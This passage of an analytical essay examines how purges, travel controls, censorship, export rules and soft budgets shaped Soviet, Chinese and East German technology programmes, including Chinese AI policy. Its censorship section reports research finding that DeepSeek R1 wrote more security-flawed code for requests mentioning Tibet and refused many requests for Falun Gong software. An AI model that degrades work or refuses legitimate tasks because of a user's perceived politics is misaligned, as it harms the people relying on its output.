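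By 1936 the secret police were building a case against what they called a group of counter-revolutionary physicists led by Landau, according to The Ukrainian Week's *A hotbed of physicists*. Landau moved to Moscow in early 1937. That autumn the police shot Shubnikov and the heads of two other laboratories. *Highlighting Ukrainian Contributions to the Development of the Field of Particle Physics* (2026) counts 16 arrests among the institute's scientists, including Landau's, and eight executions.

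The authorities also drove out almost all the foreigners. They handed Weissberg and the German physicist Fritz Houtermans to the Gestapo, and Houtermans later worked in Germany's nuclear programme. Landau spent a year in prison before Pyotr Kapitsa and others secured his release. In 1941 he explained why liquid helium can flow without friction, which later won him a Nobel Prize. His friend Moisei Korets, arrested as his co-conspirator, spent 14 years in the Gulag.

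The institute survived. *Low Temperature Physics in Kharkov* describes how Boris Lazarev took over Shubnikov's laboratory in 1938 and continued its work. In 1940 Fritz Lange, a German whom the police had left alone, and two Soviet colleagues proposed a uranium bomb to the government, which ignored them. After the war the state chose the institute to host one of its special laboratories, according to *Ukrainian contribution to particle physics* (2025).

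But the institute lost its place at the front of its field. Shubnikov had shown that some superconducting alloys respond to a magnetic field in two stages. Landau's student Alexei Abrikosov published the first full theory of this in 1957, 20 years after Shubnikov's death, and hospital scanners now rely on magnets made from such materials. Both the purge and the German occupation of Kharkiv, which lasted for much of the war, contributed to the institute's decline. The Soviet Union still had enough physicists to build a bomb that others had shown to be possible, but the purge had removed some of those most likely to make new discoveries.

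The Soviet regime put some imprisoned engineers back to work. Sergei Korolev nearly died at a Siberian gold mine before the police moved him to a prison design bureau, and he survived to join the Soviet space programme partly by luck. He and Glushko both worked on aircraft and rocket engines as prisoners.

### Rocket and satellite builders in the Cultural Revolution

Zhou Enlai's protection of China's weapons scientists had serious gaps, above all in the missile ministry, where two factions were fighting for control. In June 1968 members of one faction beat Yao Tongbin to death. Yao was a metallurgist who had studied in Birmingham and returned to run the institute that developed materials for China's rockets. His death prompted Zhou to order a list of specialists for the army to protect.

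Zhao Jiuzhang, a geophysicist who had trained in Berlin, wrote to Zhou Enlai at the end of 1964 to propose a satellite. He led the institute designing it until Red Guards and his own colleagues turned on him. After months of denunciation, he took a fatal overdose of sleeping pills in October 1968. The satellite went into orbit 18 months later.

By then Sun Jiadong, a missile engineer, had taken over the design. He cut most of the scientific instruments and concentrated on getting the satellite into orbit, where it broadcast the tune "The East Is Red". The programme reached its goal partly because other engineers were available and partly because Sun simplified the satellite.

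The Chinese state's control over jobs also reduced the harm. In Germany, losing a star scientist kept others away from a department. But the Chinese state assigned graduates to the missile ministry, and they could not refuse, even if they had heard what happened to Yao. A private AI company that has to compete for researchers is much more like the German departments.

Much of the damage came later. In 1965 China's leaders approved a plan to develop four missiles in eight years, but the most ambitious, the intercontinental DF-5, did not fly its full range until May 1980. The missile was technically difficult, but the feud in the ministry also went on for years, and the leadership had to send in new managers in 1975 to end it. Universities did not admit students by examination between 1966 and 1977, so the programme also had fewer well-trained young engineers to replace the people it lost.

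### Why China's first astronauts never flew

Shuguang, meaning "dawn", was a project to launch two astronauts in a small capsule. Mao approved the selection of a crew in 1970, and planners hoped for a flight in 1973. The air force chose 19 from more than a thousand pilots.

In September 1971 Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country after an alleged coup plot. The air force commander, one of his closest allies, went to prison. Astronaut training stopped, and the leadership cancelled the project in 1972, officially for lack of money. Mao reportedly said that China should deal with affairs on Earth first.

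The timing suggests that politics ended the project, which had just lost its patrons in the air force, but Shuguang could not have flown in 1973 anyway. The Long March 2 rocket it needed failed seconds into its first flight in November 1974, and China did not bring a satellite back from orbit until a year later.

Later leaders' decisions are better evidence that money was a constraint. By 1978 Deng Xiaoping had no reason to punish Lin's allies in the air force, but he still wanted the space programme to concentrate on useful satellites. China approved a new crewed project only in 1992, so a different leadership made the same choice for 14 years. The country's first astronaut, Yang Liwei, flew in 2003. Shuguang is a weak example of politics stalling a programme, because Lin's fall probably decided when it ended, but a poor country without a suitable rocket would have had to delay it anyway.

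### The removal of China's defence scientists

Since 2023 Xi's anti-corruption campaign has removed many of the people who run China's weapons programmes, and some who design the weapons. In December 2023, three missile-industry figures lost their seats on the country's main political advisory body (Hong Kong Free Press, *China ousts defence firm executives from top political body*, 2023). One of them chaired the state company that builds most of China's space rockets.

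The campaign reached eminent scientists in 2026. In February the authorities removed three members of the legislature, including Liu Cangli, who had run the country's nuclear-weapons laboratory until 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China removes 3 lawmakers with defence-sector ties after top general probed*. Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China’s Elite Engineering Academy* (2026) reports that the Chinese Academy of Engineering deleted specialists in radar, nuclear physics and missile guidance from its list of members in March. That same month, the name of Yang Wei, chief designer of the J-20 stealth fighter, disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list. He had last appeared in public in October 2024, according to Caixin's *Chief Designer of China’s J-20 Stealth Fighter Disappears From Elite Academic Roster* (2026).

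Officials gave no reasons for these removals. UDN's *中國工程院3名院士被除名 均為軍工領域專家*, a Taiwanese report, counts at least nine members removed from the two academies in three years and notes that the rules allow removal for serious academic misconduct or crimes. HK01's *盤點「消失」的軍工院士們* (2026) suggests that many were vulnerable because scientists sit on the panels that award military contracts. Some may well be guilty, and removing a corrupt manager can help a programme. But outsiders cannot check who is guilty, and an innocent designer may become afraid to support an expensive idea.

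Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) argue in *PLA Watch #18* that the effect depends on how far the campaign goes. They think targeted cases might improve coordination, while a broad and lasting crackdown would threaten the concentrated expertise that weapons development needs. It is too early to tell which has happened. Ships and aircraft now entering service were designed many years ago, so the loss of a chief designer would show mainly in the next generation.

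Morris and colleagues draw no link to AI, and the links that exist are in the armed forces and the ministries. Caixin reported in August 2026 that two former heads of the military's Science and Technology Commission, Liu Guozhi and Zhao Xiaozhe, had lost their academic titles. Liu had argued in 2017 that AI would transform warfare, so his fall from favour may affect military research on AI. The industry ministry (MIIT) lost one minister to a Party investigation in 2022, and his successor disappeared from public view and was replaced in early 2025. The ministry still issued its computing plans despite both losses. None of the people removed worked at a leading AI company.

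### Permission to travel

The Chinese government has tightened restrictions on foreign travel by AI researchers at private companies. In 2025 officials advised leading AI founders and researchers against visiting the United States but did not forbid it, according to the Wall Street Journal. By May 2026 some of them needed official approval for any trip abroad. The requirement covers founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

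Nuclear scientists, some university researchers and managers of state companies have been under such controls for years. It is unusual for Beijing to impose them on private companies, where some engineers previously only had to report their travel plans.

In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* said it was unclear whether this applied to the families of everyone on the list. The rule may be intended to make researchers return from conferences abroad, since those whose children cannot leave China have a strong reason to come home.

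New exit rules took effect on 15 September. The Standard's *China expands overseas travel curbs for top AI talent* reports that they restrict exit for people suspected of threatening the country's industrial and technological security. The separate approval system applies even to people under no suspicion. Most of what outsiders know about the approvals comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has published the number of people affected.

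### The Manus affair

Manus, which makes AI agents, shows how far Beijing will go to stop technology and people from leaving China. The company started there in 2022 and then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry began reviewing the sale in January 2026. In March the economic planning agency (NDRC) called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that both men could travel within China and that the authorities had brought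 no charges at that point.

Beijing later ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August Manus prepared to operate independently again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026).

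The direct harm to Chinese frontier AI was small, because Manus built its agents largely on other companies' models. The effect on other founders could be larger, because many had seen Manus as an example to follow and now know that moving to Singapore does not put a company out of Beijing's reach. Some will give up on selling to an American buyer, and others may start their companies abroad, before they have any staff or property in China.

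### How today's controls compare

These measures are far milder than the historical ones. The police at Kharkiv killed half of the scientists they arrested. The German government took away people's livelihoods and later murdered many who had not escaped. A Chinese AI researcher who cannot get permission to attend a conference still has his job, salary and computers. Even the travel ban on Manus's founders is much less severe than Saddam's jailing of Jafar, Iraq's chief nuclear scientist.

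Waldinger's estimates measure what happened when departments lost scientists, so they can't be used to estimate the harm from travel controls, which have so far kept researchers in place. His work is still relevant because the lasting damage in Germany came from people never joining the departments.

### Keeping researchers and attracting new ones

The controls will probably keep some researchers in China who would otherwise leave. American companies have offered a few AI researchers pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done a "very good job" of bringing AI talent home, but that these returns might now be "one way journeys".

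Suppose a hypothetical laboratory loses eight leading researchers to foreign employers each year and hires ten returning from abroad. If travel controls cut the departures from eight to three, the laboratory keeps five more people a year. The controls leave it with fewer researchers only if they also deter more than five of the ten from returning.

China depends less on returning researchers than it once did. The American think tank MacroPolo traced where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference had studied and worked. Among the top fifth, the share with a first degree from China rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent. If nearly all of those working in China had also studied there, the proportion of those with a Chinese first degree who worked in China rose from about 38 to about 60 per cent. These figures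 predate the boom in language models and the travel controls.

DeepSeek's staff fit the same trend. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of its researchers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Because DeepSeek could build R1 with such a team, China's AI programme will not stall if fewer researchers return from the United States.

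Those who do return can bring unpublished knowledge. Someone who has worked at OpenAI, as Tencent's Yao Shunyu has, knows which ideas American researchers tried and gave up. The study cited by Qian found that established researchers in America seldom go back, so the controls can deter few of them. The controls could matter more to students and young engineers who have not yet settled.

Controls may also push some young people out. A doctoral student is unlikely to be on the government's list, but one who expects to be important in five years has a reason to leave now, and friends abroad would make leaving easier. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that academics dismissed by the Nazis were more likely to emigrate if they had ties to colleagues who had left early. Chinese researchers have not lost their jobs as those academics had, but many have former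 classmates in American laboratories. Such losses would take years to show in the quality of Chinese models.

Researchers who stay could lose foreign contacts too. The harm would probably be smaller than it was at Kharkiv, because AI researchers publish online and can test each other's open models without travelling. They would still miss informal conversations about failed experiments, and foreign colleagues might visit less often if they feared being banned from leaving.

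American policy makes these effects harder to measure. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department investigated academics with Chinese ties under its China Initiative, and some scientists of Chinese origin moved to China because they felt unwelcome. If the US government makes life harder for them again, more may return despite China's travel controls. An increase in returning researchers would then be weak evidence that the controls do no harm.

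## Censorship and political control of AI companies

Chinese officials restrict AI researchers' travel because they value what the researchers know. They censor AI models because the technology, though the Party wants it, may also weaken the Party's control over what people read and do. Around 1950, Soviet leaders let ideology override their interest in genetics and cybernetics. They dropped the campaign against cybernetics within about five years, but didn't drop the one against genetics until the mid-1960s.

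### Genetics and cybernetics

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who rejected genes and claimed that crops could pass on changes caused by their surroundings. He promised to raise harvests quickly in a country short of food, and Stalin backed him. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, a leading plant geneticist and Lysenko's most eminent opponent, and he died in prison in 1943. Stalin edited the report that Lysenko gave to the agricultural academy in August 1948, and Lysenko told the academy that the Party's Central Committee had approved it. Officials then closed genetics laboratories, dismissed geneticists and removed the subject from schools and universities.

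Biologists outside the Soviet Union worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, and American farmers were already growing hybrid maize, which Lysenko opposed. About 300 Soviet scientists signed a letter against him in 1955, but Khrushchev, like Stalin, favoured him. Lysenko lost power only after Khrushchev fell in October 1964. Investigators then found that he had misrepresented results from his dairy herd.

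The Soviet campaign against cybernetics began in the early 1950s. Writers called it "a modish pseudo-science" and accused its supporters of wanting to replace striking workers with obedient machines. Baltic Worlds points out that they also called it an effective tool for building automated weapons, which contradicted the claim that it was a pseudo-science. In August 1955 the country's main philosophy journal published a defence of cybernetics by Anatolii Kitov and two other specialists, and by 1959 the Academy of Sciences had a council to promote it.

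Support for Lysenko's theory probably lasted much longer than the campaign against cybernetics because Lysenko ran institutes and controlled appointments, so he and his followers would lose their positions if the theory were rejected. The critics of cybernetics were mostly journalists and philosophers, who could drop the subject without losing anything. Stalin's death in 1953 cannot explain the difference, because Khrushchev then let cybernetics return but kept Lysenko.

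The armed forces also needed computers, and engineers built the first Soviet ones while newspapers were attacking cybernetics. The campaign therefore harmed cybernetic theory more than it harmed computer building. Errors were also easier to spot in computing than in agronomy, because a missile misses if a computer miscalculates its path, while an agronomist can blame a poor harvest on the weather.

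Once cybernetics was respectable, it helped to rescue genetics. Geneticists challenged Lysenko's followers under the name "biological cybernetics", and some physicists gave the geneticists refuge in nuclear research institutes.

AI in China is more like Soviet cybernetics than Soviet genetics. No powerful Chinese official has staked a career on a rival theory of AI, the leadership wants the technology, and anyone can compare published models. But unlike the critics of cybernetics, China's internet regulator, the CAC, has an interest in keeping its controls, because much of its influence comes from deciding what models may say.

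### The crackdown on technology companies

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. His financial company, Ant Group, was about to raise at least $34 billion in the largest share sale in history. Regulators halted the sale on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start.

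The government then cracked down on much of the industry. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi days after Didi sold shares in New York. In July 2021 it banned companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects, which destroyed a sector worth tens of billions of dollars.

Chinese regulators had some good reasons to act against Ant and Alibaba. Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans but left nearly all the risk with banks, and Alibaba had pressed merchants not to sell on rival sites. Democratic governments investigate such behaviour too. The Chinese campaign was unusual in its speed and in how little the companies could do to challenge it.

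The leadership began to retreat in April 2022, when the Politburo promised to support internet companies' healthy development. Didi could sign up new users again from January 2023, after paying a fine of about $1.2 billion. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant nearly $1 billion and indicated that the campaign was largely over. In February 2025 Xi invited a group of business leaders to a meeting, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

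Nobody has a reliable figure for what the crackdown cost. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and Alibaba's share price fell by about four-fifths in two years. But investors were also reacting to lockdowns, higher American interest rates and the threat that New York exchanges would expel Chinese companies.

The effect on new companies looks severe but is uncertain. The Financial Times, using figures from the data company IT Juzi, reported in 2024 that founders had started 51,302 companies in China in 2018 and only 1,202 in 2023. This probably exaggerates the fall, because such databases often miss young companies until they raise money, and the period includes the pandemic. The economists Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu made a better comparison and found that entrepreneurship suffered in the industries covered by China's February 2021 antitrust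 guidelines, relative to other industries.

The crackdown was probably at most one cause of China's failure to produce something like ChatGPT first. It may have limited investment, since Alibaba's spending on research and development stayed at roughly 55 to 57 billion yuan a year between 2021 and 2023, when a growing company might have increased it. But Chinese laboratories understood the idea of scale and were free to build very large models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced one with 1.75 trillion parameters, and Alibaba later announced one with 10 trillion.

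### Why control loosens and tightens

The crackdown and its end fit the Carnegie Endowment's cycle, in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. The economy matters too, because it must be able to bear the cost of strict rules. The think tank divides the record into four periods:

- **2017 to early 2020.** Leaders thought China had to catch up, so they spent heavily on AI and wrote few rules.
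- **2020 to late 2022.** Chinese companies led in facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021. Leaders concluded that strict regulation would do little harm.
- **Late 2022 to early 2025.** The shock of ChatGPT came as the economy struggled. Growth had dropped to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The government eased its rules and put off a comprehensive AI law.
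- **Since early 2025.** The leaders are confident again after R1, but the economy is weak. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025, compared with a year earlier.

The account fits the timing well, but it covers only four periods. Technological confidence and economic growth also changed together in 2022, so it is hard to tell which matters more. In the first period growth was strong, at about 6.5 per cent, yet control over AI was light, which suggests that confidence matters more. Part of the pattern may also have a simpler cause, since governments often start to regulate an industry only once it is large.

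If leaders do behave this way, their fear of losing control outweighs their wish for the technology only while they think they already have it. That would limit the damage, because they would relax controls when they saw that China was behind. It would also mean that Chinese companies lose time whenever the leadership overestimates how advanced they are.

### The generative AI rules, before and after

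In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules requiring providers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. No developer could have fully complied, because a language model learns from billions of web pages, many of which contradict each other. A model can also make mistakes even when its sources are right.

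Chinese scholars discussed the draft and published suggestions for softening it, and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The Carnegie Endowment calls the pushback unprecedented for Chinese AI policy. The final rules, published that July, included many of the suggestions.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
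| Models not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |
| Forbidden output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Providers must act promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No separate fine |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Unchanged |

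Officials gave way on the demands that would have stopped development but kept those that protect the Party. The exemption for models not offered to the public matters most for frontier research, because it lets laboratories train and test models internally without first satisfying the censors.

The episode is good evidence that Chinese regulators can quickly correct a technical mistake when companies and scholars point it out. But they did so when the leadership felt behind, so it is weaker evidence of what they would do if a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

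### How a model gets permission

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must usually assess it and register it with the authorities first. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) built this system on one it had created for recommendation algorithms in 2022, during the crackdown on technology companies. Those rules included demands too vague to enforce, such as spreading "positive energy", but they gave officials practice in dealing with AI companies.

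A technical standard of early 2024 turned the political requirements into numbers. It lists 31 risks, beginning with attempts to overthrow the socialist system, and sets tests for them:

- The company must not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful.
- It must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When people check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, 90 per cent must be acceptable.
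- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions.
- It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to answer, including ones about China's political system and history.

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything that mentions politics. A company can also pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, whereas the April draft allowed none.

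The company submits its results to the provincial office of the CAC, and officials run their own tests. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The staff had to ask other companies what to change, and the process took months.

A delay of a few months is damaging when a model may be out of date in half a year. But it delays sales rather than research, because the laboratory can work on its next model in the meantime. Large companies with staff in Beijing can also withstand the delay more easily than new ones. The system has not prevented companies from entering the market, since 238 generative AI services registered in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

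Officials may also fear chatbots less than they first did. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that a forbidden answer to one user threatens the Party much less than a post that millions share. Beijing has still added requirements, and companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

### Does censorship make a model less capable?

Many tests show that Chinese models evade political questions or distort the answers. These tests provide little evidence about whether the models are worse at mathematics, programming or science, which matter more for a technology programme.

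In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, tried to remove the censorship from DeepSeek's R1. Experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company retrained the model on roughly 40,000 prompts about them. The new version, R1 1776, answered questions about those topics, and its scores on mathematics and reasoning tests stayed almost the same. If censorship had been suppressing R1's general ability, removing it should have raised the scores.

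CrowdStrike, an American security company, found a narrower kind of harm in November 2025. Its researchers asked R1 to write programs and added irrelevant details to some requests, such as that the program was for a customer in Tibet. They ran each combination of 50 programming tasks and 121 variations five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

Without such details, 19 per cent of R1's programs had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests for software for Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the program.

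The researchers thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. They suggested that training R1 to follow the Party line might have taught it to associate certain words with bad behaviour in general, which led it to write flawed code, but they did not prove this. The result concerns one model and a small set of sensitive words, so most programmers would never notice the effect.

Neither experiment measures what DeepSeek might have achieved if it had put its compliance effort into research. Measuring that would require training two models from scratch with the same compute, one under Chinese rules and one without them, and no laboratory appears to have published such a comparison. On present evidence, censorship takes up Chinese developers' time and makes their models somewhat less reliable on sensitive subjects, but there is no sign that it makes the models much less capable overall.

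### Controls on exporting models

In 2026 Beijing became more concerned about what foreigners could obtain from Chinese laboratories. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes a month of meetings between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, which covered limits on foreign access to the best models, both published and unpublished. One source said officials had also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund start-ups.

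The formal proposal, which the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry (MOST) published on 16 October, was milder. It would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence to export another 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The banned technologies would include models trained on the most sensitive class of Chinese data and software that writes malicious code to attack critical systems.

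Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the conditions under which a large model's weights, source code and design would need a licence. Any one of them is enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

DeepSeek's V3, the model behind R1, falls well below the first two limits. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or one-thirtieth of the limit. Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 is over the second limit.

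Most future flagship models will also exceed the parameter threshold. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ranking test is harder to plan around, because a model's rank depends on what other companies release.

The exemptions greatly weaken these limits. The controls do not cover technology already published in an open release or academic paper, or online use of a restricted model. A company would need a licence to install the model on servers abroad, but the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences for installation on the company's own servers and for open-source releases.

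Even with automatic licensing, developers would not be entirely free to publish, because the first release of a restricted model would go through the ministry. Officials would know about it in advance and could change the procedure if the model alarmed them. The controls no longer apply to a model once its developer has released it openly.

One part of the package took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered in less than a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some models it had not yet released, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Registration mainly gives the ministry information,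 and registered companies may still need a licence if the controls become final.

Companies seem to have influenced the draft, as they did in 2023. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports two Beijing lawyers' view that officials changed an earlier version to address several of the industry's concerns. The lawyers were speaking to an outlet linked to state television, so they had little reason to mention concerns that officials ignored.

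The public consultation ended on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the measures as a proposal. Only the registration requirement was in force by then.

### Beijing's reasons and the companies' response

The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes its warning that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure. The ministry also says that other major economies have similar controls and that the proposal is not aimed at any country. State media also call the revision routine, as in Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026).

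Safety is a convincing reason to restrict malicious code, but the draft also restricts design technology for advanced AI chips and methods of connecting clusters of more than 10,000 processors, which few hackers could use. Those restrictions look more like an attempt to protect China's industrial position. Two of the sources for the July report said officials were also deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. The officials may have wanted something to bargain with.

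Developers have already changed what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models in November. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

This is the clearest case so far of Chinese companies deliberately limiting a model's abilities after a signal from the government. But it concerns one dangerous skill, which American developers also restrict. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company that gives away its best model has less to sell. If other developers follow Alibaba, Chinese AI will lose some of the foreign users and outside improvements that open release has brought, even if the government never refuses a licence.

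### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report alleging that seven Chinese companies had misused its Claude models on a large scale. The report claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive data from their own users to Claude. Later that month The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating both companies.

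Officials visited the companies' offices and questioned executives and staff, according to etnet's *AI股｜傳DeepSeek和月之暗面遭內地調查*. The officials were still assessing how serious the breaches were and why they had happened, and had not decided on any penalties. No decision had become public by early December.

The inquiry has not visibly slowed either company. DeepSeek registered its models with the Commerce Ministry in October, and Moonshot closed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. Chinese developers released those 16 models in a single month that autumn, with DeepSeek and Xiaomi in the lead. In 2020, by contrast, regulators stopped Jack Ma's share sale within days of his speech.

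The CAC still faces a trade-off in this case, because a strict ruling would protect Chinese users' data but make it harder for Chinese laboratories to catch up. To distil Claude, the laboratories must send questions to an American company, and some of those questions may contain users' secrets. American companies are already trying to block this traffic. In November, etnet relayed a Reuters report whose sources blamed those efforts and the chip controls, rather than Beijing's rules, for delays to the next flagship models from Z.ai and Moonshot.

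## Corruption and money without discipline

A government that leaves its engineers alone can still give its money to companies that waste it or to managers who steal it. Most people agree that authoritarian technology programmes waste a great deal, but they disagree about whether waste can stop a programme or only makes it expensive. A rich country can perhaps afford five chip plants to get one that works, while a small country may run out of money on the first.

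### Why officials keep paying

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state companies in socialist economies rarely went bankrupt, however much they lost. He called this the soft budget constraint. A company that expects the state to rescue it has less reason to control its costs. Kornai linked the problem to the close administrative ties between companies and the authorities that funded them, which let managers renegotiate their budgets after the money ran out.

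Officials may keep funding a project even when they know it was a mistake. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) explains why, using a model by Eric Maskin and Mathias Dewatripont. In an example with invented numbers, every project costs 100 a year. Fast projects finish in one year and make a profit, while slow ones take two years and return 150. The funder can't tell which is which until it has spent the first 100.

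A slow project loses 50 overall, so no funder would knowingly start one. But once the funder has spent the first 100, stopping would lose all of it, while spending another 100 would reduce the total loss to 50, so the funder keeps paying. Managers can predict this, so those with slow projects apply for money too.

More generally, let each year cost 1 and let R be the return the funder expects after the costs of supervision. A slow project is worth starting only if R is above 2. After the first year, it is worth finishing if R − 2 is greater than −1, so R only has to be above 1. If R is between 1 and 2, the funder will finish a slow project that it regrets starting.

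If no single funder can afford both years, the manager of a slow project must persuade a second funder, who will want a share of the return. The first funder then keeps less of the return, so it supervises less carefully and the project becomes worth less. If the expected return falls from 150 to 90, nobody will put in the second 100. Managers who expect this don't start slow projects.

Maskin and Xu conclude that making state companies compete for customers will not solve the problem if they all depend on one source of finance. A government that also cares about jobs has even more reason to keep a project going.

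Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, find that a state that cannot commit to closing bad projects later will also screen proposals more heavily at the start, and its committees will reject some promising ideas and delay others. The harm is greater when less is known about a project in advance, so soft budgets should hurt original research more than copying a proven design.

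The model is about bad investments, but a state may want benefits that a project's profits don't reflect. If a slow project would give a country its only secure source of chips, an official may be right to finish it even though a private investor would close it. East Germany's leaders defended their microelectronics programme in roughly this way.

### East Germany's one-megabit chip

According to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), the East German Communist Party's Central Committee learned in 1977 that the country was up to nine years behind the leaders in microelectronics. This lag threatened its exports of machinery, which increasingly needed modern electronics. The government put billions of marks into research and tried industrial espionage. In 1986 it ordered a research centre in Dresden to work with the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena to develop a one-megabit memory chip.

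Engineers presented the chip to the Party leader, Erich Honecker, on 12 September 1988. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's record *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, some employees had swapped the original for a similar part shortly before the ceremony, and one of them still has it.

Dresden did make the chip, but only in small quantities. Marotz writes that each one would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart, which Toshiba had been mass-producing for two years. The cost gap had grown with each generation. East Germany spent 40 marks on a 64-kilobit chip that cost 4.50 marks in the West, and 534 marks on a 256-kilobit chip that cost 5 to 7 marks there. An East German mark was worth less than a West German one, so these ratios exaggerate the difference, but not enough to change the conclusion.

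*Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*, a history of East Germany's main chipmaking group, puts microelectronics at about 7 per cent of the country's industrial investment between 1986 and 1990. Estimates of total spending run to tens of billions of marks but differ in what they include. Any total is also hard to compare with Western spending because East German planners set prices by decree.

In April 1988 Gerhard Schürer, head of the State Planning Commission, warned Honecker that economic policy had to change. Günter Mittag replied for the Party's economic department that investment in microelectronics was a strategic task of the first rank (*Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988*, 1988), and he won the argument. Schürer got a proper hearing only after Honecker fell in October 1989. Schürer, Beil and colleagues then told the Politburo that microelectronics cost several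 times the international level and needed more than 3 billion marks of support a year (*Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen*, 1989).

Besides bad management, the programme faced Western export restrictions, which kept East Germany from buying chipmaking equipment openly. A country of 16 million people was also probably too small to support a full chip industry under any government. Politics mattered most in the decision to continue the programme. Mittag could overrule the chief planner, and there was no second funder who could refuse to pay. The programme continued until the state collapsed.

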